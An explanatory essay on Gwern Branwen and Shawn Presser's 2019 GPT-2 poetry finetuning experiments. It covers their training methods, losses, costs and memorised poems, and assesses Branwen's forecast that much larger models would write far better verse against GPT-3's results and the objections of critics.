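# Gwern Branwen and Shawn Presser's 2019 GPT-2 Poetry Experiments and Their Prediction About Larger Models

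## What did Branwen and Presser do with GPT-2?

GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Over the rest of that year Gwern Branwen, whom the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel introduces as a pseudonymous researcher and writer, retrained it on large collections of English verse to see what poems it could write. Shawn Presser, a programmer, joined him in October, repaired the training text, then built the system that trained the largest version. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (Gwern and Presser, 2019) gives the methods, samples and costs (Branwen signs with his first name only). On the same page Branwen predicted that much larger models would write far better poetry.

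### GPT-2 and its staged release

GPT-2 works on tokens, chunks of text ranging from a single letter to a whole common word. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. A program then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once, perhaps a hundred lines of verse, and can't use anything earlier. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

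According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. OpenAI feared that people would use this model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it released only a much smaller version. In May it moved to what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and pause after each to look for misuse. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the same day. OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by then.

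Branwen calls the two smallest models GPT-2-117M and GPT-2-345M, after the sizes OpenAI first gave. In August, OpenAI put the same models at 124 million and 355 million parameters.

Branwen could train only the versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released, so his experiments followed the order of its releases. OpenAI had published no training code and declined to provide any when asked, so he used a program by a developer known as nshepperd.

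### The small model and three million lines of old verse

Even without further training, GPT-2-117M could roughly continue a famous poem. But verse was presumably a tiny share of its training text, and when given only an opening line, the model easily slid into prose. Branwen therefore finetuned it, training it further on a narrower body of text so that it kept its general English but its predictions shifted toward poems. GPT-2's poems stayed on theme much longer than those from his 2015 and 2016 experiments with char-RNNs, an older kind of network that predicts one character at a time.

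The training text, or corpus, came from Allison Parrish, who had extracted about three million lines of poetry from hundreds of books at Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. The corpus contained some 22 million words (117 megabytes). Branwen's first version did not mark where poems or books ended. It also lacked authors and titles, included some prose prefaces, and had hardly anything from after the early 1920s. Branwen learned only afterwards that a filter against offensive language had removed words such as "Pakistan" and "homogenous".

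Each training step takes a passage or two from the corpus, compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens likelier. The measure of error is the loss:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The geometric mean of p is about 0.135 at a loss of 2 and 0.37 at a loss of 1. Branwen found that the verse became decent at a loss of around 3.5 and was gibberish above 6.

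Branwen trained on a single Nvidia 1080ti, a gaming graphics card (GPU). After the first night, the loss would not fall below 2.5 because each step changed the model's weights too much, so he cut the size of the changes to a tenth and later cut it again. After 519,407 steps and 72 GPU-hours, the loss was about 2, and nearly all of the decrease had come in the first 16 hours. Branwen took this plateau as a sign that the network was too small for the corpus. He also thought the poems had kept improving after the loss stopped falling, an early hint that loss and poem quality were only loosely connected.

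The output also depends on how the program draws each token. Branwen limited the draw to the 40 most likely tokens and set a temperature, T, which makes each token's chance proportional to p raised to the power 1/T, where p is the probability the network gave it. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, the draw follows the network's own probabilities, and at high values all 40 tokens become almost equally likely. The usual setting for prose was 0.7, but it produced too many repeated lines in verse, so Branwen settled on 0.9 to 1.

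For a second version, Branwen put the number of the source book in front of every line and trained the first model further on the result. Because the number is repeated on every line, it always falls within the model's 1,024-token window and acts as a crude memory, so an imitation of Homer tends to stay in that style however long the poem runs. The numbers also gave him some control over style. To get lines in the style of Alexander Pope, he gave the model a passage of Pope without a number several times, noted which number it produced, and put that number in front of the real prompt.

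This version reached a loss of about 1.6 after 224,474 steps and 31 GPU-hours. The drop from 2 is poor evidence of better verse, because a number that repeats on every line is very easy to predict and lowers the average loss. Branwen knew of a similar case in which two people finetuned GPT-2-117M on logs of the same chat channel and reached losses of 1.95 and 2.3, entirely because only one set of logs included timestamps. He did judge, from reading the output, that the numbered version wrote better poetry.

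Scott Alexander gave the poems their first wide audience in Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry*. He had tested the ordinary small model, which produced neither rhyme nor metre, and concluded that a program that never hears sound could not learn them. The finetuned model's iambic pentameter changed his mind, though its rhyme was less consistent. When prompted with Pope, the model would produce one convincing couplet, with lines such as "A seraph trembles at the specious glove", and then lose the rhyme, then the metre and finally the grammar. One of his commenters plausibly suggested that this happens because every line the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a small departure from the style makes a larger one more likely.

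Finetuning also made GPT-2 worse at continuing Allen Ginsberg's free-verse poem "Howl". The model had produced amusing continuations before finetuning, but after training on verse from before the 1920s, it largely ignored Ginsberg's vocabulary and style.

### Copied poems

At step 50,000 of the numbered run, the model produced a sample whose rhymes were so good that Branwen grew suspicious. Its first twelve lines matched Thomas Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard" almost word for word, and the corpus held eight copies of that poem. After Gray's mention of the owl, the sample departed from the original and described the moon as a female figure. Branwen checked this continuation by searching, and found that words such as "seraph" and "Platonic" do not occur in the "Elegy" and that "some mirage" occurs nowhere in the corpus, though "blissful dreams" does. He concluded that the model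 could both memorise and compose.

A longer copy appears in sample 17 of the thousand he generated without a prompt. It reproduces 87 consecutive lines of Shelley's 105-line "To a Skylark" and stops only because the sample reached its maximum length. Since the program draws each token at random, it could reproduce that many lines only if the network gave nearly every correct token a probability well above 0.99. The likely cause is repetition in the corpus, which had about twelve copies of the poem. Popular poems appear in many anthologies, so each pass through the text trained the network on the same lines eight or twelve times.

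Searching by hand can miss copied lines. In October, Branwen and Presser picked out poems to show what a cleaner corpus could do. One opens with the first three lines of Christina Rossetti's "Song" ("When I am dead, my dearest") and then diverges from it. They printed it without comment. Other samples may well contain similar short borrowings, but nobody has counted them.

### The medium model in May

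Branwen's card had 11 gigabytes of memory, which was barely enough to train the small model on two passages at a time and too little to train GPT-2-345M on even one. nshepperd added gradient checkpointing, a technique that discards some intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, so that training uses less memory but takes longer. Even then, the table that translates tokens into numbers had to stay frozen. Adam, the method they used for adjusting parameters, stores two running averages for every parameter. Late in the run, Branwen and nshepperd replaced it with a simpler method, which freed enough memory to train the table as well.

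The run took 815,326 steps over about seven days and ended at a loss of 1.915. Branwen had expected a larger improvement on the first model's loss of 2. He said the larger model was 5% better in some objective sense that was only indirectly related to the quality of the poems.

Even the 5% is doubtful. The samples Branwen printed from GPT-2-345M include book numbers, so its training corpus must have included them too, and the proper comparison is with the small model trained on numbered text, which had a loss of 1.6. The 1.915 is a validation loss, measured separately from training, but the average training loss late in the run was about 1.85 to 1.9, still well above 1.6. So the model with three times the parameters finished with the higher loss. The makeshift training, one passage at a time and with part of the network frozen for most of the run, may explain this. Branwen still found the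 larger model's poems noticeably more coherent.

### Cleaner text and modern verse

Presser's first contribution, in October, was to restore the missing breaks. The file Branwen had used gave only a book number with each line of verse. Presser worked from a version that also had line numbers, and wrote a short script that inserted an end-of-text marker wherever the book changed and a blank line where the line numbers jumped, which usually meant a new stanza or poem. The heuristic was imperfect, but the network now trained on many separate pieces instead of a few book-length streams, and its output rambled less. They retrained the unnumbered GPT-2-117M on this text for about 30,000 steps, which took more than 16 hours, and reached a loss of about 1.73. They went back to the smallest model because Branwen was using it in a parallel experiment on training models from human preferences.

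The other gap was modern poetry. Branwen found a public dataset of the poems on the website of the Poetry Foundation, an American literary organisation, with their titles, authors and subject tags. After he cleaned it, it was 20 megabytes, a sixth the size of the Gutenberg corpus. Training on this text alone reduced the loss to about 0.60 within some 10,000 steps. Branwen was surprised, and suggested that modern poetry is so much like prose that it is easy for GPT-2 to predict, "which doesn't strike me as a compliment". He may be right, but the regular layout of titles and tags would also lower the loss, and a corpus this small is easier to memorise.

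Finally they trained on both corpora together for another 20,000 steps and reached 1.61. Next to the 1.73 for old verse alone, this looks like progress. Suppose, however, that one model predicted each corpus exactly as well as the specialised versions had done, with losses of 0.6 and (rounding) 1.7. Weighted by size, its loss on the mixture would be:

(1 × 0.6 + 6 × 1.7) / 7 ≈ 1.54

Branwen gave this as about 1.55. The combined model's 1.61 is slightly worse, so the model had not become better at predicting either kind of verse. The average fell because a seventh of the text was now much easier to predict. Branwen concluded only that the model could handle both corpora well, and noted that its samples did not differ much from the earlier ones.

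### The large model and the swarm

When the full GPT-2 came out in November, Branwen's graphics card had too little memory to train it. At the usual four bytes each, its 1.5 billion parameters take up about 6 gigabytes, and the adjustments computed at every training step take up another 6. Together they exceed the card's 11 gigabytes before the network has processed any text. Speed was also an obstacle, because the medium model had taken a week to train and the full model, more than four times the size, would take at least a month.

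Branwen and Presser tried to reduce the memory that training needed by storing the model's numbers in a shorter format. At first the model printed only exclamation marks, because one constant in the code was too large for the format. After they fixed this and halved the context window, training could run on the GPU, but the conversion had damaged the model and it produced only garbage. Another short format was too slow.

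They turned to TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks and rents out over the internet. They first used one through Colab, Google's free notebook service. Each training step initially took about a minute, and the TPU froze unpredictably, at one point every half hour. Each freeze lost all work since the last saved copy of the model, so Presser wrote a watchdog program to detect freezes and restart training. Branwen then paid for TPUs on Google's commercial cloud, but those froze too.

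Presser's solution was to use many TPUs at once. A Google research programme granted the pair free credits within three hours of their application, enough for a hundred TPUs of the cheap kind that Google may reclaim at any time. Each TPU is a separate computer on Google's network, and copying a model of several gigabytes back and forth was the bottleneck. Normally, each machine computes its adjustments to the model, sends them to a central machine, and waits for it to merge them all and send out a new version. With so many TPUs, the machines would have spent nearly all their time waiting, and if one had frozen, they would all have stopped.

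In the "swarm", as they called it, the TPUs no longer waited for one another. Each trained its own copy of the model and repeatedly sent a fraction of its latest parameters to the central machine, receiving an updated fraction in return, regardless of how many steps the others had done. Every copy was therefore partly out of date, but this kind of training tolerates a good deal of such error. A TPU that froze or disappeared had little effect on the rest. Restarting the whole swarm, however, erased the running averages that guide the adjustments, so the loss would jump and take hours to recover.

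Partway through, the large model's loss was about 2.6. By 11 December it was 2.15. Two days later they had about 95 TPUs running and had gone back to Adam, and overnight the loss reached 1.61, matching the small model's loss on the same combined corpus. It passed 1.3 on the 15th, was near 1 on the 16th, and fell below 0.6 on the 18th, which means the model gave the right token a probability of more than one half on average. Branwen doubted that the large model was really several times better, and suspected that GPT-2-117M would also have gone below 1.6 with as much computing.

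Branwen had expected wholesale copying to begin at a loss of perhaps 1.2. As the loss kept falling, he read unprompted samples and searched for their opening lines and for the titles and authors the model attached to them, but he found little copying. He thought that prompting the model with famous opening lines would almost surely have produced copies, but he did not count this against it. By the time he and Presser stopped training, around 20 December, the samples had been getting steadily worse even as the loss improved. They attributed this to some form of overfitting, in which the network had fitted its training text at the expense of writing anything new. They kept an earlier checkpoint, the saved model from iteration 500,522.

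The November 2019 bill was $321.47, mostly for rented high-memory machines and Google's network traffic charges. December cost $199.78, which also covered a model trained on chat logs. The research credits paid for most of the TPU time, so the pair's total spending of about $520 was well below the value of the computing they used.

Branwen read about 5% of a large batch of samples from the model at a loss of 1.6 and made his selection from those. He then generated a million words of verse with the finished model, found it too much for one person to read, and asked volunteers to read portions of up to a thousand lines and copy out any good poems (Gwern, 2020, *Crowdsourcing The Best GPT-2-1.5b Poetry*).

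## What did they predict about larger models, and on what evidence?

The prediction is a few sentences in a long list of possible improvements near the end of Branwen and Presser's page. Under the heading "Make It Bigger", Branwen argued that adding parameters was still improving the output, because OpenAI's samples from its largest GPT-2 were much better than those from GPT-2-117M. The GPT-2 series also didn't seem to have reached any natural limit at 1.5 billion parameters. He concluded that networks of this kind could grow much further before extra size stopped helping altogether. He saw the same pattern in image recognition, where networks could still learn something from billions of pictures.

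Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in February 2019 that OpenAI intended to keep scaling GPT-2 up. Branwen imagined two successors, "GPT-2-huge" and, 1,000 times bigger still, "GPT-2-enormous". He wrote that the leap in quality from GPT-2-117M's poetry to GPT-2-enormous's "would be staggering". If GPT-2-enormous were 1,000 times the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it would have 1.5 trillion parameters, more than 12,000 times as many as GPT-2-117M. Branwen was comparing the weakest GPT-2 with a model far larger than any that existed then, and he gave no estimate for the sizes in between.

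Brockman was less sure what larger models would do. In an interview soon after GPT-2's announcement, he said that OpenAI would make the model 10, 100 and 1,000 times bigger but didn't know what the results would be. He thought scaling alone was unlikely to produce full reasoning.

Branwen ends his list by saying it would be exciting to see what poetry machines could write "given another 4 years", since GPT-2-117M was already far from the state of the art in February 2019 and hardware and research were moving fast. He probably wrote "another" because about four years had passed since his first char-RNN experiments. Four more years would have been early 2023, though he set no deadline.

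### Dating the forecast

Branwen kept revising the page, and its present wording mixes sentences from different years. Gwern (2019), in *March 2019 News*, listed the first version among that month's new writing as "Finetuning the GPT-2-117M Transformer for English Poetry Generation". Boing Boing's *Some pretty impressive machine-learning generated poetry courtesy of GPT-2* (2019), dated 15 March, also featured the poems, but its link to Branwen's page has "GPT-2-small" in the title. The forecast's terms "huge" and "enormous" follow naturally from "small", which suggests that the forecast was in the first version or was added soon after. The same passage calls GPT-2-1.5b "unreleased", which stopped being true in November 2019.

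Other sentences must have been written later. Branwen can't have written that the GPT-2-1.5b poems "turned out substantially better" before he and Presser had trained that model. He also notes that the projections "have since been borne out", citing GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which dates from May 2020. This is his later assessment of the prediction, not part of it. In the same note he mistakenly makes GPT-3 166 times larger than GPT-2. Dividing 175 billion parameters by 1.5 billion gives about 117, and his separate GPT-3 page has 116 (Gwern 2020).

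The forecast appears to be Branwen's alone. The *‘GPT poetry’ directory* on his site credits the page to both men, but Presser joined only in October, and Branwen wrote the text in the first person. Branwen reports Presser's opinions on hardware, such as his view that people greatly overrate the power of TPUs, but attributes no forecast about poetry to him.

The forecast was a bet only in a loose sense, since Branwen staked no money, gave no probability, and did not say who would judge the poems or how. It also depended on somebody building the model. A reader who found GPT-2-enormous only moderately better could not have proved him wrong, because he set no threshold for "staggering". But the forecast would plainly have failed if models hundreds or thousands of times larger had written verse no better than GPT-2's.

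The argument also does not justify predicting a staggering improvement. If a series of models has not reached its limit, it follows only that the next one will be somewhat better. To predict how much better, Branwen needed to know how fast quality rises with size, and had no measure of that for poems.

### Bigger models and their poems

When GPT-2 appeared, *February 2019 News* (Gwern, 2019) described it as a model ten times larger than before that brought "large gains" in generating text. Until the full version came out in November, the comparison between the smallest and largest GPT-2 relied on samples that OpenAI and its associates had generated. Branwen counted the samples in OpenAI's announcement among the best.

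He later cited two further signs that the models had room to improve. OpenAI's researchers had reported that every GPT-2 model still underfitted its training text and was still improving with more training. MegatronLM, an 8.3-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 512 GPUs, was still learning rapidly when Nvidia stopped training it. But both findings are about predicting text in general, and neither separates the benefit of more parameters from that of longer training.

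Branwen expected size to help poems in particular, because more parameters can store more knowledge and more layers allow more processing before each token. He thought this should make GPT-2-345M more coherent within its context window, but he doubted that it would hold a long poem together much better, since the window was still 1,024 tokens, the same as the small model's. The samples were consistent with these expectations. He found it easier to extract passages that made reasonable poems, and he thought the imitations of Dante and of classical epics had become remarkably good.

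In October, after Presser had restored the missing breaks in the corpus, Branwen judged the poems of the retrained GPT-2-117M, the smallest model, "competitive even with 345M". If he was right, cleaner text improved the poems roughly as much as tripling the parameters.

| Model | Training text | Hardware | Branwen's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-117M, March 2019 | old verse, breaks missing | one graphics card | much better than char-RNN |
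| GPT-2-345M, May | old verse, breaks missing | one graphics card | noticeably more coherent |
| GPT-2-117M, October | old verse, breaks restored | one graphics card | competitive with GPT-2-345M |
| GPT-2-1.5b, December | restored old verse plus modern verse | about 100 TPUs | substantially better |

Little of the evidence in the table isolates the effect of model size. Only the March and May models trained on much the same text, and GPT-2-345M spent most of its run with part of the network frozen. By December the amount of computing had also changed enormously. Branwen acknowledged that "the actual benefit from scaling up GPT-2 is smaller" than the losses implied, but he asked why anyone should bother to train the small model further when the large one was available. That reasoning is sound for someone who wants poems, but it means that nobody ran the comparison on which the forecast depended.

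The judgements of quality are also Branwen's own impressions. He knew which model had written each sample, expected the larger ones to be better, and printed the pieces he liked. Scott Alexander gave a small demonstration of how expectations can affect a reader when he slipped nine lines of Tennyson's "Ulysses" among the GPT-2 poems on Slate Star Codex as a placebo. He admitted that he would have skimmed them and assumed they contained several mistakes if he had not known they were from a famous poem, and at least one commenter was fooled. If expecting machine writing can make lines seem worse, Branwen's expectations could as easily have made the larger models' samples seem better.

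Poetry is also a forgiving test. Branwen pointed out that readers don't necessarily expect a poem to make sense or follow ordinary grammar, so they may overlook many of a mediocre model's mistakes. One of Alexander's commenters argued that epic would be the hardest form for a machine, because it needs the same main character from start to finish and GPT-2 had trouble staying consistent beyond a paragraph. Short selected passages would hide that weakness.

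### Worse loss, better poems

The most interesting evidence that size helps came from the half-trained GPT-2-1.5b. Its loss was still about 2.6, much worse than the 1.6 GPT-2-117M had reached, but its samples struck Branwen as good, "perhaps even better" than the smaller model's. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token is about 0.07 at a loss of 2.6 and 0.20 at 1.6.

Branwen hypothesized that the loss and human readers are sensitive to different things. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens depend mainly on the few words before them. Readers care less about the exact choice of grammatical particles than about whether a poem stays on its subject or becomes gibberish.

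A made-up example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that in a passage of 100 tokens only two depend on something many lines earlier, such as the name of a ship. If a model raises its probability for those two tokens from 0.01 to 0.5, the average loss falls by:

2 × ln(50) / 100 ≈ 0.08

If it instead raises its probability for each of the other 98 tokens by a tenth, say from 0.50 to 0.55, the loss falls by slightly more:

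98 × ln(1.1) / 100 ≈ 0.09

A reader would immediately notice if the ship's name changed, but would probably never notice slightly better predictions of commas and prepositions.

Branwen thought that the small model, with few parameters and layers, was poor at long-range connections but reached a low loss because it quickly learned spelling and other local details. He thought GPT-2-1.5b started out better at both and had to improve both in a limited amount of training. Partway through, its themes were already coherent, but its local predictions were still mediocre, and so was its loss. He added that OpenAI had not trained the GPT-2 models to completion, so some of the finetuning may simply have been completing their original training.

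The explanation is plausible, but Branwen did not test it. He could have measured each model's loss on words that refer back to distant lines, or shuffled the earlier lines and checked how much each model's predictions worsened. The observation is also uncertain, since he qualified it with "perhaps" and based it on poems he selected from a training log.

Later in the run the mismatch reversed, and the samples got worse while the loss kept improving. Branwen had noticed with his char-RNNs that loss became a poor guide once a network had nearly finished learning, and he found the relationship "even more opaque" in the larger GPT-2s. This matters for the forecast because loss was the only thing anyone was measuring. Even if it had fallen steadily with model size, someone would still have had to read the poems to tell whether they were improving.

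### What more data did for rhyme and metre

That spring, Alexander gave up his belief that GPT-2 could never learn rhyme and metre, writing, "I was wrong; it just didn't have enough training data." Branwen's finetuned model had no more parameters than the one Alexander had tested.

His reversal gives the forecast some indirect support, since a limitation that had looked permanent disappeared without any new kind of network. But the improvement came from more suitable training text, so it provides no evidence of what a larger model would do.

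Alexander guessed that the model still had trouble with rhyme because its training text included blank verse. That can't fully explain why its imitations of Pope deteriorated after a couplet, because he found a similar decline in the public version of GPT-2, which had no special training in poetry. In that version, the first two lines were always the best. Finetuning had evidently improved the opening lines without preventing the decline.

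### The other routes to better poems

Branwen listed many possible improvements, including size, and expected substantial gains from all of them. "Make It Bigger" itself covered better network designs and more and better text as well as more parameters. The new text would include foreign and modern poetry, which he proposed to find by training a network to pick poems out of a general crawl of the web. He called the small context window "the most painful limit". The book numbers had helped a lot as a crude memory, so he expected a real memory to help much more. The forecast is harder to check because it covers so many changes. If a later model's makers changed its size, data and memory together and it wrote better poems, we could not tell which change was responsible.

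Some of the proposals concerned how a program draws words from a finished model. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. This leaves few candidates when a few tokens hold most of the probability and more when it is spread widely, which greatly reduces repetition. Branwen also suggested tree search, in which the program explores several continuations and can abandon a bad one. Ordinary sampling can't revise earlier words, whereas a poet can go back and change the line that made the rhyme impossible. But a search for likely text tends to find repetitive text. Douglas Summers-Stay had a simpler method for rhyme, which was to keep generating lines until one matched a rhyme in a rhyming dictionary.

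Branwen's most ambitious proposals would have changed the goal of training. He argued that predicting the next word differs from choosing a good one, just as predicting a human Go player's next move differs from playing Go superhumanly well. Rhyme and metre are also properties of whole lines and poems, not of single tokens. In preference learning, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two poems, and a second network, the critic, learns to predict those choices. The language model is then trained to write poems that the critic rates highly. The person compares the new poems, which reveals the remaining faults, and the cycle repeats. Branwen hoped that this would reward coherence, surprise and well-placed rare words, and he imagined a website where visitors could rank poems at any hour.

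He tried the method himself from late 2019, on both music and poetry. It seemed to reduce repetition and worked better for music than for poems, but it didn't improve either dramatically, perhaps because he had collected too few ratings.

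## Did GPT-3 bear the prediction out?

GPT-3 largely bore out the prediction for poetry, though nearly all the evidence from poems is Branwen's own reading of them. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2-1.5b and about 1,500 times as many as GPT-2-117M. OpenAI also trained it on far more text and doubled the context window to 2,048 tokens, but otherwise hardly changed the design. GPT-3 was still only about a ninth the size of a hypothetical "GPT-2-enormous" with 1.5 trillion parameters.

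### Prompts in place of finetuning

*GPT-3 Creative Writing* (Gwern, 2020) describes how Branwen tested GPT-3 in June 2020 through OpenAI's API, which let outsiders send text to the model and get its continuation back. He would have liked to finetune GPT-3 on verse, as he had done with GPT-2, but it was too large for him to train and the API didn't yet offer finetuning. Instead he used prompting, writing the opening of a text and letting the model continue it, with its parameters unchanged.

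A prompt has to make clear what kind of text should follow. When Branwen asked for literary parodies, the model kept writing one-line reviews of famous novels, or fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. After he wrote the first two or three sentences of a sample parody, the model finished it and produced dozens more.

Finetuning had given GPT-2 knowledge it lacked and kept it from drifting from verse into other text, such as a news article about Donald Trump. GPT-3 drifted much less even without finetuning. Branwen thought its more varied training text might be the reason, but also suspected it was better at inferring what a prompt was for. He was sure finetuning would improve GPT-3 too, but wondered whether the gains would be nearly as large as GPT-2's.

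Branwen judged that GPT-3, with no special training in verse, wrote better poems than his finetuned GPT-2-1.5b. He even thought its average prompted poem was better than those of almost all teenage poets, though he made no formal comparison. GPT-3 could also do things he had not seen GPT-2 do, such as parody a named author's style on request.

### How many samples for one good poem?

Branwen wanted to quantify the improvement, but he thought the usual metrics were uninformative because nobody could say what a small drop in loss, or a 5% gain on a reading-comprehension benchmark, meant for fiction or verse. He instead used the number of samples he had to read to find one worth showing to others.

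| Model | Samples read per poem kept, as Branwen recalled | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-117M | a few hundred | 300 |
| GPT-2-1.5b | 50–100 | 75 |
| GPT-3 | 3–5 | 5 |

The two steps differ greatly in size, so they are easier to compare per tenfold increase in parameters. From GPT-2-117M to GPT-2-1.5b, the parameters grew about 12.8 times, or 10 to the power 1.11, and the reading fell from 300 samples to 75, a factor of 4:

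4^(1/1.11) ≈ 3.5

From GPT-2-1.5b to GPT-3, the parameters grew about 117 times, or 10 to the power 2.07, and the reading fell from 75 samples to 5, a factor of 15:

15^(1/2.07) ≈ 3.7

The first tenfold increase therefore cut the reading by a factor of about 3.5, and the second by about 3.7. The similarity of these factors depends heavily on the values chosen, so it may not reflect a regular law. If "a few hundred" means anything from 200 to 400, the first factor could be anywhere from 1.9 to 6.5, and the second from 3.0 to 5.5.

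The figures are also rough. Branwen gave them from memory, he alone judged the poems, and his standard for a poem worth showing may have changed as the models improved. The ratio for GPT-3 applies only "once the prompt is dialed in", so it leaves out whatever he read while adjusting the prompt. He was comparing a finetuned GPT-2 with a prompted GPT-3 trained on a different corpus. These figures can't show how much of the gain came from adding parameters.

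Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss, because GPT-3 needed only a tenth as many samples as GPT-2-1.5b on the least favourable reading of his figures. The ratio can't show whether GPT-3's best poems were better than GPT-2's best, because it measures only how often a model meets a fixed standard. It also can't fall below one sample per poem, so it could have registered little further improvement after another tenfold increase.

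### Copies, loops and bad rhymes

GPT-3 was larger but still had some of GPT-2's faults. It still got stuck in loops, repeating itself until the text became gibberish. This didn't surprise Branwen, since GPT-2-1.5b had seemed almost as prone to looping as GPT-2-117M.

GPT-3 also still recited famous poems. Branwen could not get a new version of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" under any setting. Even when he inserted lines in which the vorpal sword bounced off the Jabberwock, the model went back to Carroll's text. The API's "best of" option, which generates several continuations and keeps the most probable one, made such copying worse, as one would expect, because the model assigns a memorised poem a high probability.

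Rhyme was the greater disappointment. GPT-3 rhymed reasonably well at times, but Gwern found that rhyme had improved much less than almost everything else. Users who wanted to prove him wrong got it to produce some common rhymes, but failed when they asked for new ones or specified the words.

Branwen blamed GPT-3's trouble with rhyme on tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the network receives only an identifying number for each, such as 30,888 for "nine". The number carries no information about spelling or sound. "Sally" may be split into "Sal", "l" and "y", none of which is the token for "s", and two words that rhyme perfectly may have no token in common. A person can see that "light" and "night" share an ending, but the network has to infer the connection from texts that use the two words in rhyming positions. It has to do this separately for each pair,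 and there may be hardly any examples of rare pairs. OpenAI accepted this drawback because a text can be a third as long in tokens as in characters, so more of it fits into the context window.

Other tasks that depend on letters and digits support the explanation. GPT-3 solved anagrams considerably better when Branwen put a space between the letters, which gave each letter its own token. Acrostics worked only when he exposed the relevant letters in a similar way. The programmer Matt Brockman found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved several-fold when he wrote large numbers with commas.

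Branwen tried to improve the rhyming by spacing out the letters and adding phonetic spellings to the lines, but neither brought a comparable improvement. He noted that he had been unable to test GPT-3 with a proper encoding, so his explanation remained a plausible guess. Ordinary sampling also cannot revise earlier words, which may have been a second cause that better spelling information would not fix.

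If Branwen was right, larger models would improve at rhyming only slowly, as they memorised more rhyming pairs. Rhyme was therefore an exception to his general enthusiasm for larger models, and an important one for traditional verse.

### A blind test with prose

Branwen always knew which model he was reading. Clark, August and colleagues (*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, 2021) avoided this problem by giving 780 online workers five short passages each, some by people and some by a model, and asking who had written them. The models were GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2, neither finetuned, and both received the same prompts, with three human-written examples. Each worker saw only stories, only news or only recipes, and text from only one of the models.

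| Passages | Correct guesses, GPT-2 or human | Correct guesses, GPT-3 or human |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the workers could pick out GPT-2's texts slightly more often than chance, but not GPT-3's. The change was largest for stories, the only creative category.

This comparison is fairer than Branwen's in one respect, because both models worked from prompts, though few people used GPT-2 that way. But passing for human is a low standard. The passages ran to little more than a hundred words, and the human stories were unfiltered Reddit posts. The workers also judged about two thirds of all passages in the GPT-3 groups to be human, and their comments dealt with spelling, grammar and style far more than with meaning. Practicing on three sample passages and then seeing the right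 answers raised their accuracy to 55%. GPT-3's writing evidently no longer had the surface faults that hurried readers look for. The experiment did not test whether anyone would enjoy its stories, and it included no poems.

### From poems to a theory of intelligence

Branwen drew a conclusion from GPT-3 that went far beyond poetry. *The Scaling Hypothesis* presents the idea that intelligence emerges when simple networks and learning methods are given enough varied experience and computation. On this view, abilities that seem to need a clever new design will appear once a plain design is large enough.

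The argument starts from the observation that networks take shortcuts. A small network can lower its loss on arithmetic by memorising sums, and a table of tens of thousands of them may take up no more room than a general method of addition. But text from the whole internet contains too many sums to memorise, so learning to add eventually becomes the most compact way to predict them. Branwen thought the same pressure explained what OpenAI called meta-learning, GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt. GPT-3's training texts were so varied that inferring the kind of text worked better than learning each kind separately.

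Branwen's main evidence was that GPT-3's loss had continued to fall along the same curve as that of smaller models. This surprised him because, in the year after he predicted a staggering leap, results from MegatronLM and other models had led him to think that the curve was starting to bend and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. His doubt makes GPT-3 better evidence for scaling, since the result went against a sympathetic observer's expectation, but it also shows that he did not hold the 2019 forecast very firmly.

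The curve tracked loss, and Branwen admitted that nothing in the standard benchmarks would lead anyone to expect GPT-3's wit and inventiveness. He pointed to the samples as evidence of those qualities. *Predictions for GPT-N*, an essay that looked only at the benchmarks, was more cautious. It extrapolated OpenAI's results and estimated that about half the tested skills would gain little from larger models. One commenter objected that translation scores, for example, didn't capture GPT-3's ability to turn Chinese poems into English that read like poetry and to annotate the allusions, though this, like Branwen's view of the samples, was one enthusiastic user's impression.

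### The case that little had changed

The most sustained objection came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner who liked these models and ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2. Within days of the release of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, nostalgebraist (2020) called it disappointing, saying it merely repeated the lesson of GPT-2 with bigger numbers. A year later, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) argued that most of the great advance had already happened in the smallest of the new models. He thought greater size made their existing strengths more reliable and easier to reach but added no fundamentally new ones.

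He accepted that larger models write better samples, and that Branwen's ratio was a natural way to measure this. But he objected that the ratio counts failures without regard to their kind. Two students with different weaknesses can both get half the questions in a maths test right, one because he knows only half the techniques and the other because he knows them all but lapses unpredictably. He argued that language models lapse unpredictably, and that a larger one goes on for longer before it fails but fails just as senselessly. His example was a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore is killed and later turns up in a hospital wing, before the text turns into a cheerful review recommending the film. Failures like this can go unnoticed in an average such as the one Clark and colleagues reported, if most passages are bland enough to pass and a few are absurd.

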